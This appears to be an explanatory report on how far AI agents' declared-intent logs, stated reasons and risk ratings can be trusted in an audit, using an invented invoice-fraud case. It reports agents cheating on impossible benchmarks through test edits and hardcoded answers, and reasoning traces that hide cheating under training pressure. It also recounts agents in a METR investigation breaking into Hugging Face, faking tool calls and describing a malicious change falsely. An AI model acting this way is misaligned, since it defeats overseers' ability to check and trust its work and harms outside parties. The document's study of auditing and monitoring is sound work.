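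Careful reading worked much less well. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%.

Records can also have accidental gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, the records of 19 out of 28 runs lacked tool calls, though each record looked complete. An investigator could not have learned from those records what the agent had tried first. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

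The experiments covered only five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes. They also relied on an honest operator to keep the outside log, which would be worthless if the operator rewrote it. To check the log, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and every one matched it exactly.

The provider's copies could be especially useful for declared-intent records, because a declaration is text the model wrote. If Harrow & Pike's agent runs on another company's model, that company may have a copy of the original declaration. If someone at Harrow & Pike rewrote the reason after the loss, the new version would not match that copy.

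### Claims an auditor can check

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, published in October 2026, offers a general method for deciding what a log can show. It borrows from accountants, who ask before they accept an engagement whether there are suitable criteria and whether they can get the evidence. A claim about an agent is auditable only if it specifies four elements before anyone reads the records. Suppose Harrow & Pike says that its agent "declares every payment". An auditable version might specify:

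- **Policy and version:** version 3 of the payment policy, which requires the recorder to store a declaration before each payment.
- **Actions and period:** all payments the agent made from the company's main bank account in October 2026.
- **Records and their writers:** the declaration log, written by the company's recorder, and the payment records, written by the bank.
- **Decision rule:** what the auditor must find in these records to reach each verdict.

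The auditor can find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. One authenticated exception is enough to contradict it. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records cover every payment and that each payment complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

The paper illustrates an undecidable case with an invented email, tx-31. The firm's policy requires a grant, which is a signed permission from an authorization server, for each external email with an attachment. The agent's log names no grant for tx-31 and lacks the identifier that would link the email to entries in other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. A grant may well have existed, so reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

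The paper also proves that an auditor can never reach "supported" from the company's own records alone. In the invoice case, if the log contains only entries 1 and 2, both in order, the agent may have made just those two payments, or it may have made a third without a declaration that the log omits. The log is the same either way, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third payment, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

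Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't change this result, because the missing payment doesn't alter any of them. The auditor has to test completeness separately from integrity, using a record that the agent and its operators don't write. The paper calls whoever keeps that record a "second writer". It also adds a condition about whether approvals cover the exact details of an act.

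The proof assumes that the company may leave acts out of its log but never invents them, and that the second writer is accurate. Dai and colleagues' fabricated sentences show that the first assumption can fail, but inventing entries only makes a company's log harder to rely on. The method is untested, since the paper's records were all made up for teaching.

The paper builds on *Auditable Agents*, in which Nian and colleagues set out five dimensions of auditability:

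- **Action recoverability:** whether the record shows what happened.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** whether it shows the context, including retries and approvals.
- **Policy checkability:** whether it can settle if the agent complied with a rule.
- **Responsibility attribution:** whether it shows who or what was responsible.
- **Evidence integrity:** whether the record has protection against changes.

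Their integrity scale runs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed, but even a signed log can omit acts. They measure omissions under action recoverability, as the share of relevant acts that appear in the record. An auditor can't calculate that share without knowing the total number of relevant acts, which has to come from a source other than the log.

Delay is a poor reason to skip the cryptography. Nian and colleagues report that checking a tool call against policy before it runs, and writing a signed, hash-chained record of it, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Finding a second writer to record every kind of act is likely to be harder than adding the cryptography.

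### Matching the log to the bank's records

For payments, the second writer already exists. Suppose Harrow & Pike hands over a log with two entries, and it verifies. The auditor asks the bank for its own list of payments that morning:

| Bank's records | Declaration log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 3,140 dollars to account ending 2206 | Entry 1 | Declared |
| 48,200 dollars to account ending 7719 | Entry 2 | Declared |
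| 9,750 dollars to account ending 7719 | No entry | No declaration found |

Auditors can test the log's completeness by checking that every payment in the bank's records has a log entry. Checking the log entries against the bank's records tests what auditors call occurrence, meaning whether the recorded events happened. An entry with no matching payment might be made up, or it might be a request that the recorder refused, in which case the log should also contain the refusal.

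The third payment contradicts the company's claim only if the agent made the payment and the company has handed over the whole log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a similar case in which a mail gateway shows four emails but a signed log shows three. The verdict on the fourth email is undecidable because a person may have sent it from the same account. If Okafor and the agent share a bank login, Harrow & Pike has the same problem. Giving the agent its own login would solve it.

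A bank statement usually gives only the date of a payment. To confirm that the declaration came before the payment, the auditor would need the bank's record of when the instruction arrived, and either an outside timestamp or a hash in the payment reference to establish when the declaration was made.

The bank's records also cover only payments from that bank. They don't show the emails the agent sent, the supplier details it changed, or its failed attempts. If the recorder refused the Lindqvist payment at a confidence of 0.60 and allowed it at 0.80, the bank received only the second request. If the company then deletes the first attempt from its log, the model provider's copy may be the only remaining evidence of it.

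## Whether the agent did what it declared

An auditor who finds a declaration for every payment in the bank's records still has to check that each declaration describes the payment it is paired with. How much this check proves depends on what the auditor compares. Suppose Harrow & Pike's agent honestly fell for the forged email. The Lindqvist payment then passes three of four possible comparisons:

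| Grade of correspondence | Declared | What happened | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action name | payment:execute | payment:execute | Yes |
| Same arguments | 48,200 dollars to account ending 7719 | 48,200 dollars to account ending 7719 | Yes |
| Same effects | Invoice LT-3382 settled | A fraudster has the money and Lindqvist is still unpaid | No |
| Same purpose | Pay a supplier what the company owes | The agent was trying to pay the supplier | Yes |

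Software can compare names and arguments exactly. To compare effects, someone has to observe the outcome, preferably someone other than the agent. Nobody can observe purpose, so the auditor has to infer it from everything else. If an attacker controlled the agent, only the last row would change.

### What "commitment verification" compares

In the last step of the Intent Declaration Primitive, the recorder checks only whether the declared action name and the executed one are identical strings. Sato calls this commitment verification and writes, more broadly, that it "verifies that the agent's actual action matches its declared intent".

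For the Lindqvist payment both strings are "payment:execute", so the recorder signs a result of MATCH. It would have signed the same result for a payment of 482,000 dollars, or for one to a company that had never sold Harrow & Pike anything. It doesn't compare the goal or the reason with anything. Sato's companion draft on the agent loop requires the recorder to store the declaration word for word and forbids it to validate the content beyond its format.

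A mismatch is also hard to produce because the agent sends the action's name in both the request and the declaration, in a single call, and the draft requires the two to be the same. The check can therefore catch an agent that wrote two different names, or a faulty recorder that carried out the wrong action, but not an agent that misdescribed a payment. If the recorder finds a mismatch, it has to raise a warning, but by then the payment has already been made.

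The log records a match as IDP_COMMITMENT_VERIFIED. A judge or insurer who saw that label beside the Lindqvist payment could easily take it as a finding that the agent had kept to its stated goal.

### Comparing arguments

Checking arguments is a stricter test than checking names, but it works only if the declaration includes the arguments, which free text often omits. In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 96 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Many were ambiguous, such as a request about "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx". In two of the set-ups, a planning model wrote each command with a statement of its goal, and a second model approved or refused the command. Where the second model could see the goals, the goals named only 2 of the 16 objects that the agents changed, while the commands named all 16. Where it couldn't,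 the goals named 4 of 54 and the commands named 39.

In another set-up, the planning model had no tools. It had to submit a short contract naming the objects and the intended change, and a second model wrote the command from the contract and the user's own words. The contracts named all 56 objects that changed. The design nearly guaranteed this, because the second model couldn't see the computer system and could act only on what the contract named.

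The agents changed something without authority in 10 of the 96 runs, and each time the contract had already named the wrong object. When the researchers clarified part of the wording, the agents acted more often and changed wrong objects in 29 of 96 runs, again after naming them. The planning model had misread an ambiguous request, so the agents did what they had declared. An auditor could find these errors by comparing the contract with what the user had asked for.

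In the invoice case too, a declaration with a field for the account number would have matched the payment, because the agent would have entered 7719 and then paid 7719. To catch the fraud, software would have to compare that number with a list of accounts the company trusts. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for agents that delegate work to each other, makes a similar comparison. It permits an action only if the agent holds an active grant that covers the action's purpose label, operation, data labels and destination. A grant that allowed payments only to suppliers' existing accounts would have stopped the Lindqvist payment because of its destination. The purpose check alone would have allowed it, since "supplier payment" falls within "accounts payable" whoever receives the money.

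Agents may also omit the declaration. Wang and colleagues told a model working alone to write a line marked "INTENT:" before each change, stating the objects, the change and the user's words authorizing it. They told it the lines would be logged and sampled for audit, but nothing read them during the run. Only 14 of the 30 runs that changed anything contained such a line. The model made unauthorized changes in 10 of 96 runs, against 15 of 96 without the instruction, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

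### Comparing effects

Sato's companion draft does include a check on effects. Before a session, the agent declares an outcome that includes a set of conditions, each with a field, an operator and a value, such as "invoice status equals paid". When the session ends, the recorder tests the final state against them. The Lindqvist payment would pass, because the recorder reads the status from the company's own invoice record, which changed to "paid" when the money left. A useful condition would depend on someone outside the company, for example Lindqvist confirming receipt.

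*Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for what happened after a request. In its example, an industrial control system carries out a configuration change, but the service it was meant to reconfigure fails to restart. The software that ordered the change still receives a success message because the command was sent. A receipt tied to the restart would reveal the failure. The Internet-Draft leaves it to the reader of the receipt to compare the actual outcome with the expected one. For the invoice, a receipt from the bank would prove that 48,200 dollars reached account 7719, but not that the account belonged to Lindqvist.

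### The EPISTEME experiment

In *EPISTEME*, from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, the harness also checks the declared type of each shell command against the effects it has measured. The agent must choose from seven types. Three are read-only:

- **collect-info:** looking at something to understand it.
- **test-hypothesis:** running an experiment.
- **verify:** repeating a known check on finished work.

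The other four allow changes:

- **setup:** preparing the environment.
- **change-state:** making a lasting change that is part of the job.
- **revert:** undoing an earlier change.
- **cleanup:** removing temporary files that the agent created.

The harness refuses any command whose type is missing or not on the list, or whose reason is shorter than 20 characters. Otherwise it runs the command and applies fixed rules to any changes in the files. It records a contradiction if the effects prove the type false, as when a "read-only" command changes a file or a "cleanup" deletes a file the agent didn't create. It issues only a warning for suspicious wording in a command, because the command may have had no effect. The harness separately flags any change to a file that the operator has protected.

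In one example, an agent declares test-hypothesis and runs a command that disables line 22 of a test file. That line is a check the agent's program may have been unable to pass. A reader can't tell from the command alone whether the agent was experimenting or trying to get rid of the check, but the harness records a contradiction because the file has changed.

To find out whether this exposes misconduct, the researchers used ImpossibleBench, a set of 206 programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Each task is to write a function that fits a written description and passes some tests, but the benchmark's designers altered the tests to conflict with the description. An agent should report the faulty test, but it can cheat by editing the tests or writing code that returns the wrong values needed to pass. Two open-weight models attempted every task. The researchers used fixed rules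 to identify the runs in which the agent cheated. Two people then judged whether the agent's stated reasons disclosed the cheating, without knowing which model had written them or what the harness had found.

| | Qwen3-235B | Mistral Large 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 197 | 203 | 400 |
| Runs that cheated | 18 | 31 | 49 |
| Stated reason disclosed the cheating | 14 | 30 | 44 |
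| Effects contradicted the declared type | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The log exposed 44 of the 49 cheating runs (90%) because the agents had written down what they were doing. One gave as its reason a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". The three contradicted runs were all among those 44, so comparing types and effects exposed no additional runs.

In three of the five unexposed runs, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that only described the problem, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." The reason was probably true, since the designers had planted wrong values, but it left out what the agent was about to do. In the other two, the agent changed its code and gave a general reason.

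### Why the mechanical check did so little

The agents made most of their changes with file-editing tools instead of shell commands. The harness fills in the type for those tools, so the agent declares no type that the effects could contradict. In all 33 runs where an agent tailored its code to the tests, it did so with file-editing tools.

*EPISTEME* suggests extending the check by requiring a declared type for file edits too. That would help with an agent that disguises an edit as an experiment. It wouldn't help with the lookup table, because the seven types separate reading from writing but not honest work from cheating. Writing the table is a lasting change that forms part of the job, so change-state would be an accurate label.

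The sandbox also made the agents' effects unusually easy to observe. It cut off the network and confined the agents to a single workspace, so every lasting change was in files that the harness could compare. A payment agent's effects, by contrast, appear in bank accounts and other people's inboxes.

### When candour has a cost

In this experiment the agents had little to lose by being candid. The harness recorded its findings but never acted on them, and the instructions covered only how to use the harness. The agents may not have represented a lookup table as something to hide. The result also comes from just two models, neither among the strongest available.

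A system that both records declarations and decides which actions to allow could discourage candour. If Harrow & Pike's software holds every payment whose declaration mentions an unconfirmed account, an agent that leaves out this detail will complete more payments. A developer who then trains the agent to complete payments will reward the omission.

Some evidence suggests that training can make a model's stated reasoning a less reliable record of what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's reasoning trace. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in its trace. The share of cheats that the trace failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process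 couldn't see the trace, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. Declarations could be at least as vulnerable as traces, because they exist for other people and software to judge.

Training may also encourage candour. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a model reports on its own conduct after finishing a task and earns a separate reward based only on the report's honesty. A model that cheated keeps its reward for the task and can earn another by admitting it. In one experiment, the researchers used a judge model that was easy to fool. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the confessions became almost 100% accurate.

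This method may not carry over to advance declarations. A confession can't undo the reward for the task, but a candid declaration may lead the gatekeeper to refuse the act, in which case the agent earns no reward. Barak and colleagues also caution that a model may confess honestly when answering the questions people ask, but not about matters they didn't think to ask about.

### How much a mismatch proves

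Sato makes a good case that a mismatch between declaration and act is valuable evidence. An auditor can identify one without relying on the agent's candour or a theory about its motives. If an agent declares a command read-only and the command changes a file, the declaration was wrong. If the Lindqvist declaration had named the supplier's old account and the money had gone to 7719, Harrow & Pike would know that either the agent had misdescribed the payment or something had changed the destination afterwards, and could start looking for the cause there. With only a payment log, they would have no sign of either problem.

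Agents often depart from their declarations without any sign of deceit. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans for ordinary tasks, such as navigating websites and fixing software, and then carry them out one action at a time. A run counted as keeping to its plan if the agent completed every checkable step in the declared order, with extra steps allowed in between. On three of the four benchmarks, the detailed results show agents keeping to their plans in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark (the paper's summary gives 22% to 45%). Agents kept to long plans least often. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of its shortest plans and 6% of those with more than ten steps.

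A departure from a ten-step plan is therefore weak evidence of misconduct, especially as an agent may have good reason to change course when it learns something new. If an agent declares a single payment one second before making it, it is much less likely to have an innocent reason for changing the amount or account, so a change would be far more suspicious. A mismatch between declared and actual effects is harder to interpret, because the agent may have done exactly what it declared and a tool may have failed, as in the configuration example.

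The absence of a mismatch proves very little. In the *EPISTEME* experiment, 49 of 400 runs cheated, or about 12%, and the harness contradicted only 3 of those 49. Even if it contradicted none of the honest runs, 46 of the remaining 397 runs cheated, which is still about 12%. The paper doesn't report how many honest runs were contradicted, so its figures don't show how strongly a contradiction points to cheating either.

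An agent can also avoid contradictions by declaring its intent vaguely. "Process accounts payable", for example, fits almost any payment. A company that penalises mismatches but accepts vague declarations will tend to get vaguer ones. Harrow & Pike could require the payee, amount and account number in separate fields, and have the recorder block any payment that differs from them. An agent that declared the old account could then not pay 7719. If it declared 7719 instead, the software could check that number against the supplier's details before any money left.

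## Whether the stated reason was the real reason

An agent can declare a payment accurately, down to the account number, and still give a false reason for it. The stated reason in record AP-20931 is "invoice matches purchase order; supplier sent new bank details". The agent may have weighed both facts. But suppose the forged email also warned that a late payment would hold up the next timber delivery, and the agent paid mainly because of that. Harrow & Pike could not then tell from the log that its agent gives way to urgent emails.

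A stated reason is faithful if it produced the decision, even if the reason is false. Lindqvist never sent new bank details, but if the agent paid because it mistakenly believed the email was from Lindqvist, its stated reason is still faithful.

*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" differently, to describe a step of reasoning that is supported by the evidence available to the agent. The paper's system makes an agent check its reasoning for six kinds of fault, such as missing assumptions and circular arguments, and repair the faulty steps before it acts. That might have helped with the invoice, because "supplier sent new bank details" assumes that the email was genuine. But the check tests whether a reason is good, and an agent can give a good reason that had nothing to do with its choice. A company that logged only the repaired reasoning would also lose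 the faulty version, which may be the better clue to what went wrong.

### Testing a stated reason

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something and watching what happens to the answer. In one method, they plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), then gave them more multiple-choice questions. The models chose (A) more often and justified it with arguments about the question instead of mentioning the pattern.

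Another method is to alter the model's written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, also in 2023, cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the written reasoning probably had little influence on it. How much the answers changed varied widely between tasks.

Models that reason at length before answering disclose more of what influenced their answers, but they still leave a lot out. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

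An investigator could test for influences in the invoice case too, by running a copy of the agent on the same emails a hundred times with the warning about the timber delivery and a hundred times without it. If the agent paid 90 times with the warning and 35 times without, the warning had a large influence that the declaration left out. The test would work only if the company had kept the model version, instructions and inputs that the agent used. It would find only influences that somebody thought to vary. The results would show what the agent tends to do in that situation, which is good evidence, but not proof, of what happened at 09:14 on 6 October.

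### Reasons that don't lead to the decision

An agent's account of a decision can be wrong in two ways. The decision may not follow from the reasoning, or the agent may do something other than what it decided. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured these separately in Texas Hold'em poker, where software can work out a sensible move for every decision. For each of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner), four copies with different instructions played 200 hands at the same table.

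The agents nearly always carried out the decision they stated. When they had to put it on a labelled line, their move contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek and 1.8% for Gemini, though DeepSeek's figure excludes the 38% of its replies that had no usable line. When Wang used a simple program to pick the decision out of free text, the apparent contradiction rate was 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. The program often mistook a move the agent had mentioned and rejected for its decision. An auditor who searches free-text reasons for contradictions could make the same error, which is a good reason to give the declared action its own field.

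To test the reasoning, Wang had agents write down two numbers, a rule and a decision. The first number was equity, roughly the agent's chance of winning the pot. The second was the pot odds, which is the price of staying in the hand as a share of the pot after paying it. If an agent must pay 10 chips to stay in and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10 / (50 + 10), or 0.167. The rule was:

```
fold    if equity < pot odds
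raise   if equity > pot odds + 0.05
call    otherwise
```

In one hand, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, and correctly restated the rule, which was to raise whenever equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05. The threshold was therefore 0.217, and Haiku should have raised. It decided to call instead, explaining that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength", a consideration that doesn't appear in the rule. Haiku then called, so comparing its declared and actual moves would not have revealed the error. A reader can find it by checking the stated numbers against the rule, which requires no knowledge of poker.

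Haiku misapplied its own rule like this in 11.3% of 1,928 decisions, and DeepSeek in 3.1%. All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications were more cautious than the rule. In further games, Wang told some of the agents to apply the rule mechanically and leave out remarks about the quality of the hand. Those agents misapplied the rule in 6.8% of decisions, compared with 13.9% for agents without that instruction. The remark about "marginal strength" therefore probably reflected a real pull towards caution that competed with the rule. Haiku's explanation was partly faithful even though the rule it cited had not produced the decision.

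Harrow & Pike could use the same idea by requiring the agent to fill in the rule and the facts separately. An entry that read "new account: yes; telephone confirmation: none; rule: confirm new accounts by telephone; decision: pay" would contradict itself, and software could hold the payment. Such a contradiction is strong evidence that the stated rule didn't produce the decision. A consistent entry is much weaker evidence that it did, because the decision may follow from the rule and still have another cause.

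The check also can't detect whether a stated fact is false. Wrong estimates of equity accounted for 38% of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, slightly more than misapplied rules did. The Lindqvist declaration has a similar fault. A matching invoice and new details from the supplier would support paying, but the supplier hadn't sent any new details. None of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026, and Haiku misapplied the rule more than three times as often as DeepSeek, so a company would need to measure the model it uses.

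### Choices that settle before the text states them

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined when a model makes its choice. It tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a text-based maze where the model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model reasoned before moving left, right, up or down.

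The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to pick a move. Its preference often changed early on, about six times per decision on average, then settled, typically about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the text committed to a move. In all but one, the preference had settled before that point, usually by more than 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model therefore wrote much of its reasoning after its choice had settled.

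The model's written reasoning affected its choice of move. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second-favourite move was correct, the model usually switched to it. It switched every time if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even at 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases. When the researchers gave the model the beginning of its reasoning from a different position in the maze, it tended to choose the move that matched that reasoning.

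A declaration comes at the end of this process. In Sato's design, the agent sends its reason with its request, by which time its choice has probably settled. The order of the fields also matters, because a language model writes from left to right and a reason written after the action's name can't have influenced that name. Putting the reason first fixes the order, but the choice has probably still settled by then. An investigator with the full reasoning trace would probably learn more from the early part, where the agent was still moving between options.

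Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model, when asked separately, correctly reported that a wall blocked a move and yet chose that move. Three cases from one small model in a toy maze don't establish how common this is, but they are a reason to be careful when lawyers argue, as they are likely to, that a fact recorded in an agent's trace influenced its action. If Harrow & Pike's agent had written "new account, no confirmation on file" in its trace, that would show it had processed the fact, but not that the fact had any effect on the payment.

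### When someone grades the reason

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes, as it did in the training run that Google analysed. Unmentioned cheats rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all cheats, while signs of cheating rose by 26%. Suppose the number of cheats also rose by 26%. For every 100 cheats at the start, there would be 126 at the end, but the number openly discussed would fall from 89 to 80. An auditor who counted only those would report that cheating had fallen by about 10%.

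Training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A model that loses reward when it writes about a shortcut can avoid the loss by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and on a hard task, not writing about it is usually easier. The same applies to any field in a declared-intent record that affects an agent's reward. If a developer rewards well-reasoned declarations, the agent will learn to write reasons that look good to whoever scores them. If the developer penalises low confidence, the agent will report higher confidence whether or not its decisions improve. An auditor should therefore ask the developer whether declarations or traces played any part in training, and treat any field that did as weaker evidence.

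The developer may not know whether the stated reason was the real one. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes several such accidents at Anthropic, a leading AI company. (The "CoT", or chain of thought, is the reasoning trace.) Redwood Research warns that people may see a model behave badly and wrongly conclude from a misleading trace that the behavior wasn't intentional. Developers may also use one model's traces to start training the next, which could then inherit some of the concealment. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic doesn't currently rely much on reading traces in its own risk assessment.

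Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning trace doesn't guarantee that the trace is accurate. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that when training included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's output, models learned to cheat on tasks while their traces described solving them honestly. A plausible explanation is that the original model mostly wrote about honest work, so the penalty preserved that kind of writing while the reward changed what the model did.

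Models also differ in how well they can control what their traces contain. According to Cheng, as of October 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more of this control than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures the ability didn't exist yet. An expert who vouched for the model's traces at that time would have lacked an important fact about them.

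### METR's search for a motive

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of them took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is one of the most serious attempts so far to infer agents' reasons from what they wrote. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board.

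METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly after information about how the automated scorer worked, rather than the answers to the test. Many of them had tasks that a flaw in the benchmark had made impossible, and were looking for a way to make a fake solution pass. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so an investigator with only a log of actions would have struggled to explain why the agents went to so much trouble.

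METR based its conclusion on what the agents did as well as what they wrote about themselves. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers more than two days before the attack, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them. Activity fell off once many of the runs had ended and the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. Both facts fit the agents' stated motive. METR also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

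METR writes that this "seemed" to be the case, and is less sure of its understanding here than in simpler cases. Because the transcripts were so long, its investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that they had deliberately misled it. METR also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, although the ones METR found were small and obvious tests.

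The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in falsifying their reasoning. METR isn't sure why. It suggests, as one possibility, that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning traces because OpenAI tries not to train on them. If so, the traces were useful to METR partly because nobody had graded them, and they could become less useful if companies start rewarding or punishing agents for what they contain.

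One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless and inaccurate description. The description closely resembled a declaration because it was short, attached to the act and available for others to read. It would have deceived anyone who relied on it. Even the AI agent that summarised the episode for METR did not explicitly say that it was deceptive.

Experiments can provide evidence of motive that doesn't depend on an agent's honesty. *Why do models task game* examines why models try to get credit for tasks without doing them as intended. It found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro does this depends on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success earns points. A crude habit wouldn't change with the model's beliefs about oversight. Harrow & Pike could run a similar test by telling some copies of its agent that an auditor will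 review the day's payments and telling others that no one will. If the agent queried new bank accounts only when it expected a review, the company would learn something about the agent's motives that its declarations probably wouldn't contain.

### How people's reasons compare

People don't reliably report their own reasons either. In a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

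In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, sometimes pointing to features that only that face had. Their explanations were fluent and seemed sincere, the same qualities that make an agent's false reasons hard to spot.

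A person's stated reason can be unreliable and still be useful evidence of the real one, and the same is true of an agent's. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) found that a second model could catch o3-mini cheating on coding tasks by reading its reasoning trace, and that this could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In the *EPISTEME* experiment, the stated reasons disclosed most of the cheating.

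Google's figures give an idea of how much a clean trace is worth. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 runs cheat, and that honest runs never mention cheating:

| Share of cheats the trace doesn't mention | Runs with a clean trace | Of those, runs that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 911 | 11 (1.2%) |
| 36.4% | 936 | 36 (3.9%) |

Before reading the trace, an auditor would put the chance of cheating at 10%. A clean trace lowers it to 1.2% for the model at the start of training and 3.9% at the end. Both reductions are useful, but the auditor can't tell from the trace which figure applies, so somebody has to measure how often that model leaves things out of its traces on similar tasks and under similar incentives. Without that measurement, the reason given in record AP-20931 is some evidence of the real reason, but it's hard to say how strong.

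An investigator who has kept the right files can rerun a copy of the agent several hundred times from the morning of the payment, with the email worded differently, to see whether it would have made the same decision. This gives agents an advantage over human witnesses, because nobody can rerun Okafor's decision to approve the payment.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model computes each next word from large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program, to detect particular information in them. If a probe for suspicion of fraud gave a strong signal while the agent was writing "risk: low", an investigator would have evidence against the declaration that didn't come from anything the agent wrote.

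In the maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues trained probes of this kind. Before the model began to reason, the probes could detect from its activations whether it was carrying the key and whether the door was open, with 100% accuracy on positions not seen in training. They could also estimate how firmly the model had settled on a move. But when the researchers edited the activations at the same point to push the model towards a particular move, the edit worked only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random edit of the same size. Replacing all the activations in a short stretch of the reasoning worked 20.8% of the time.

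These results show that researchers can find information inside a model without being able to show that it controls what the model does. The model may still have used the information, because other edits might have worked. A signal for fraud inside an agent would be good evidence that the agent had detected the danger, but much weaker evidence of why it paid.

Nobody can yet fully explain how a large model's internal activity leads to a particular decision. Some researchers are trying to translate parts of that activity into ordinary text, although the translations can also be wrong. In a dispute, an investigator could compare such a translation with the agent's declared reason. If the two disagreed, the investigator would know where to start rerunning the agent.

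Harrow & Pike probably couldn't obtain one by itself. A company that rents a model over the internet normally receives only the text, so it would need the model's developer to save the activations or reproduce them later. The developer might have reasons to be careful about what it finds, particularly if Harrow & Pike is thinking of suing it.

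## What a self-assigned risk rating is worth

In record AP-20931, the agent rated the risk of the Lindqvist payment "low". The payment went to a fraudster, but that alone doesn't make the rating wrong, since low-risk acts sometimes go badly. Judging the rating requires a definition of what the agent was rating and a record of how the other payments it rated "low" turned out.

### Three meanings of one number

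An agent that attaches a number to a payment could be estimating the chance that company policy permits it, the chance that it succeeds in settling the invoice, or the harm to expect from it. Expected harm is the chance of failure multiplied by the loss. With invented figures for two of that morning's payments, the three come apart:

| | Brandt Fittings, known account | Lindqvist Timber, new account |
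|---|---|---|
| Chance that policy permits it | 99% | 99% |
| Chance that it succeeds | 99.9% | 95% |
| Expected harm | 0.1% of 3,140 dollars, or about 3 dollars | 5% of 48,200 dollars, or 2,410 dollars |

Sato uses the confidence level in the Intent Declaration Primitive to express how sure the agent is that an act is appropriate, regardless of the possible loss, so it isn't a risk rating.

A real risk rating has to draw on several facts, and *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) lists six: how harmful the act is in itself, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can step in first, and whether anyone can undo it. Models don't reliably adjust to these facts. When the researchers removed the chance to review an act before it took effect, models acted unsafely in 52.3% of the cases they had previously handled safely.

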